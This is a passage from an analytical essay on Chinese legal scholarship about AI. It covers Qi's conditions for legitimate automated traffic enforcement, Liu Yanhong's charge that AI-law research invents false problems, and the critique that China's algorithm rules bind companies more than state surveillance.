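Whether automated enforcement stays legitimate depends, for Qi, on three conditions:

- **Secure and trustworthy systems.** The police must keep the camera accurate and make sure that nobody can tamper with its records.
- **A scientific scale of discretion.** The steps in the table must follow the seriousness of the offence. It is doubtful, for instance, whether 78 on an empty road at midnight should cost the same as 78 outside a school at eight in the morning.
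- **Social consensus.** The public must accept that algorithms apply administrative rules.

Qi rests all three on lawful procedure and substantive justice. Chinese law already requires some of this procedure. Since 2021 the Administrative Penalty Law has required officials to check a camera's record before using it as evidence, and it forbids them to restrict the accused person's right to present a defence.

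Among these conditions, Chinese agencies have worked most visibly on the scale of discretion. In *Technological Control in Administrative Discretion*, Liu Xing (2022) notes that the State Council's General Office called in January 2019 for AI systems to help officials exercise discretion, and that the environment ministry asked for electronic discretion systems two years later. Liu finds that such systems can make decisions more consistent but may make them less just in individual cases, because a standard format never fits every set of facts and officials come to depend on that format. An official who checks 400 fines in a shift will probably confirm nearly all of them.

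Liu Xing therefore wants legislation to define which decisions agencies may digitise, and wants officials and machines to decide together. Qi's three conditions are weaker on this point because they appear to allow an agency to decide ordinary cases without an official. Zhou's sister would then have to rely on an appeal.

### Liu Yanhong's charge of false problems

Some Chinese lawyers think much of this literature should not exist. The best-known attack came from Liu Yanhong (2019), a criminal lawyer at Southeast University who won the same young jurists' award as Qi in 2014. In *A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in AI Law Research*, Liu accused colleagues of labelling anything automatic "AI". One example was research that treated theft from cash machines as a problem of the AI age, although China had installed its first cash machine in 1987. Another was the excitement over Sophia, a talking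 robot that was given Saudi citizenship in 2017. Liu dismissed Sophia as a publicity stunt.

Liu mainly criticized proposals to make AI systems legal persons or to punish them for crimes. Liu argued that deleting a robot's data is a repair and cannot be a punishment, because the robot feels no pain. In Liu's view, AI had only raised questions about how to apply existing knowledge in new settings and had not challenged the basic theory of law.

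Liu does not name Qi in the text or notes, and most of the criticisms do not apply to him. Platforms that rank, price and exclude people existed when Qi wrote, and Liu accepts that algorithmic discrimination had already appeared in many fields and would be much harder to remedy than older kinds of unfairness. The two hold similar views on legal personhood. In 2025 Qi insisted on human parties and free will, which excludes the robot defendants that Liu found absurd.

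Qi and Liu do disagree about basic theory. Qi wants to rebalance rights and obligations because of AI, while Liu thinks existing doctrine is adequate. Chen's case gives Liu some support, because a court could deal with much of it under ordinary contract law by making the platform prove that it had grounds to close the shop. Qi's argument is stronger when many people each lose a little. If software costs each of a million sellers 30 yuan, hardly any of them will sue, even under a better rule of evidence.

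Song and Zhao concede much of Liu's criticism. Some research, they write, merely relabels technical problems as legal ones or grafts computing terms onto law, and new concepts that lack definite content of their own may turn out to be old ones with digital names. They defend the field by dividing it into three stages. Lawyers first use digital technology as a tool, then study the legal problems it causes, and may eventually rebuild legal theory around it. Song and Zhao place most Chinese work in the first two stages, where Liu's complaint about basic theory has less force, and describe the third as a higher goal that researchers have yet to reach. Qi was already aiming at the third stage in his 2018 paper, so he has a greater need than most to show that the old theory fails.

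Sun Jianwei (2026), in *How Law Journals Should Respond to Digital Law*, reports that critics still often accuse the field of being anti-intellectual and dealing in imaginary problems. But Liu's 2019 description of AI in the courts as a convenience on the level of dictation software is now badly outdated.

### The state's use of AI

A more serious criticism of Qi is that his emphasis on private power draws attention away from the state. The journalist Oiwan Lam makes this argument in general terms, without mentioning Qi, in Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026). Since 2022 China has issued rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and the labelling of AI content. Lam considers the duties on companies sound and fair but finds no restriction on state power, while the authorities use facial recognition to fine people for jaywalking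 and illegal parking. Lam somewhat overstates the point, since China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also covers state bodies, though with broad exceptions. But the rules do constrain companies more than the state, and a theory that locates the main danger in companies is easily compatible with that imbalance.

The line between horizontal and vertical power is also hard to draw in practice. Meng Tianguang and Wu Peilin (2024) find in *Algorithmic Politics* that some of the algorithms used in governing come from government alone, while others come from government working with companies or social groups. A person wrongly flagged by a system that a company runs for the police faces both kinds of power at once. So does a user whose post a platform deletes to satisfy a regulator, as in Kong's account.

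Qi's work partly answers the criticism. He never wrote that the state had become harmless, and in 2018 he described state and non-state power as creating the new order together. His 2019 article dealt with the state as a protector of speech, so it does little to address the worry about the state as a censor. His 2025 article addresses more of the criticism because it covers the state's own machinery and holds officials to human-centred principles.

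Even so, the conditions in that article concern whether an automated system works properly, and they barely cover what the state should never automate. A camera network that followed every pedestrian in a city could be secure and carefully graded, and it might even pass the test of social consensus. Lam writes that most people in mainland China have come to accept facial recognition cameras as a normal and convenient part of public life, and adds that they had no choice.
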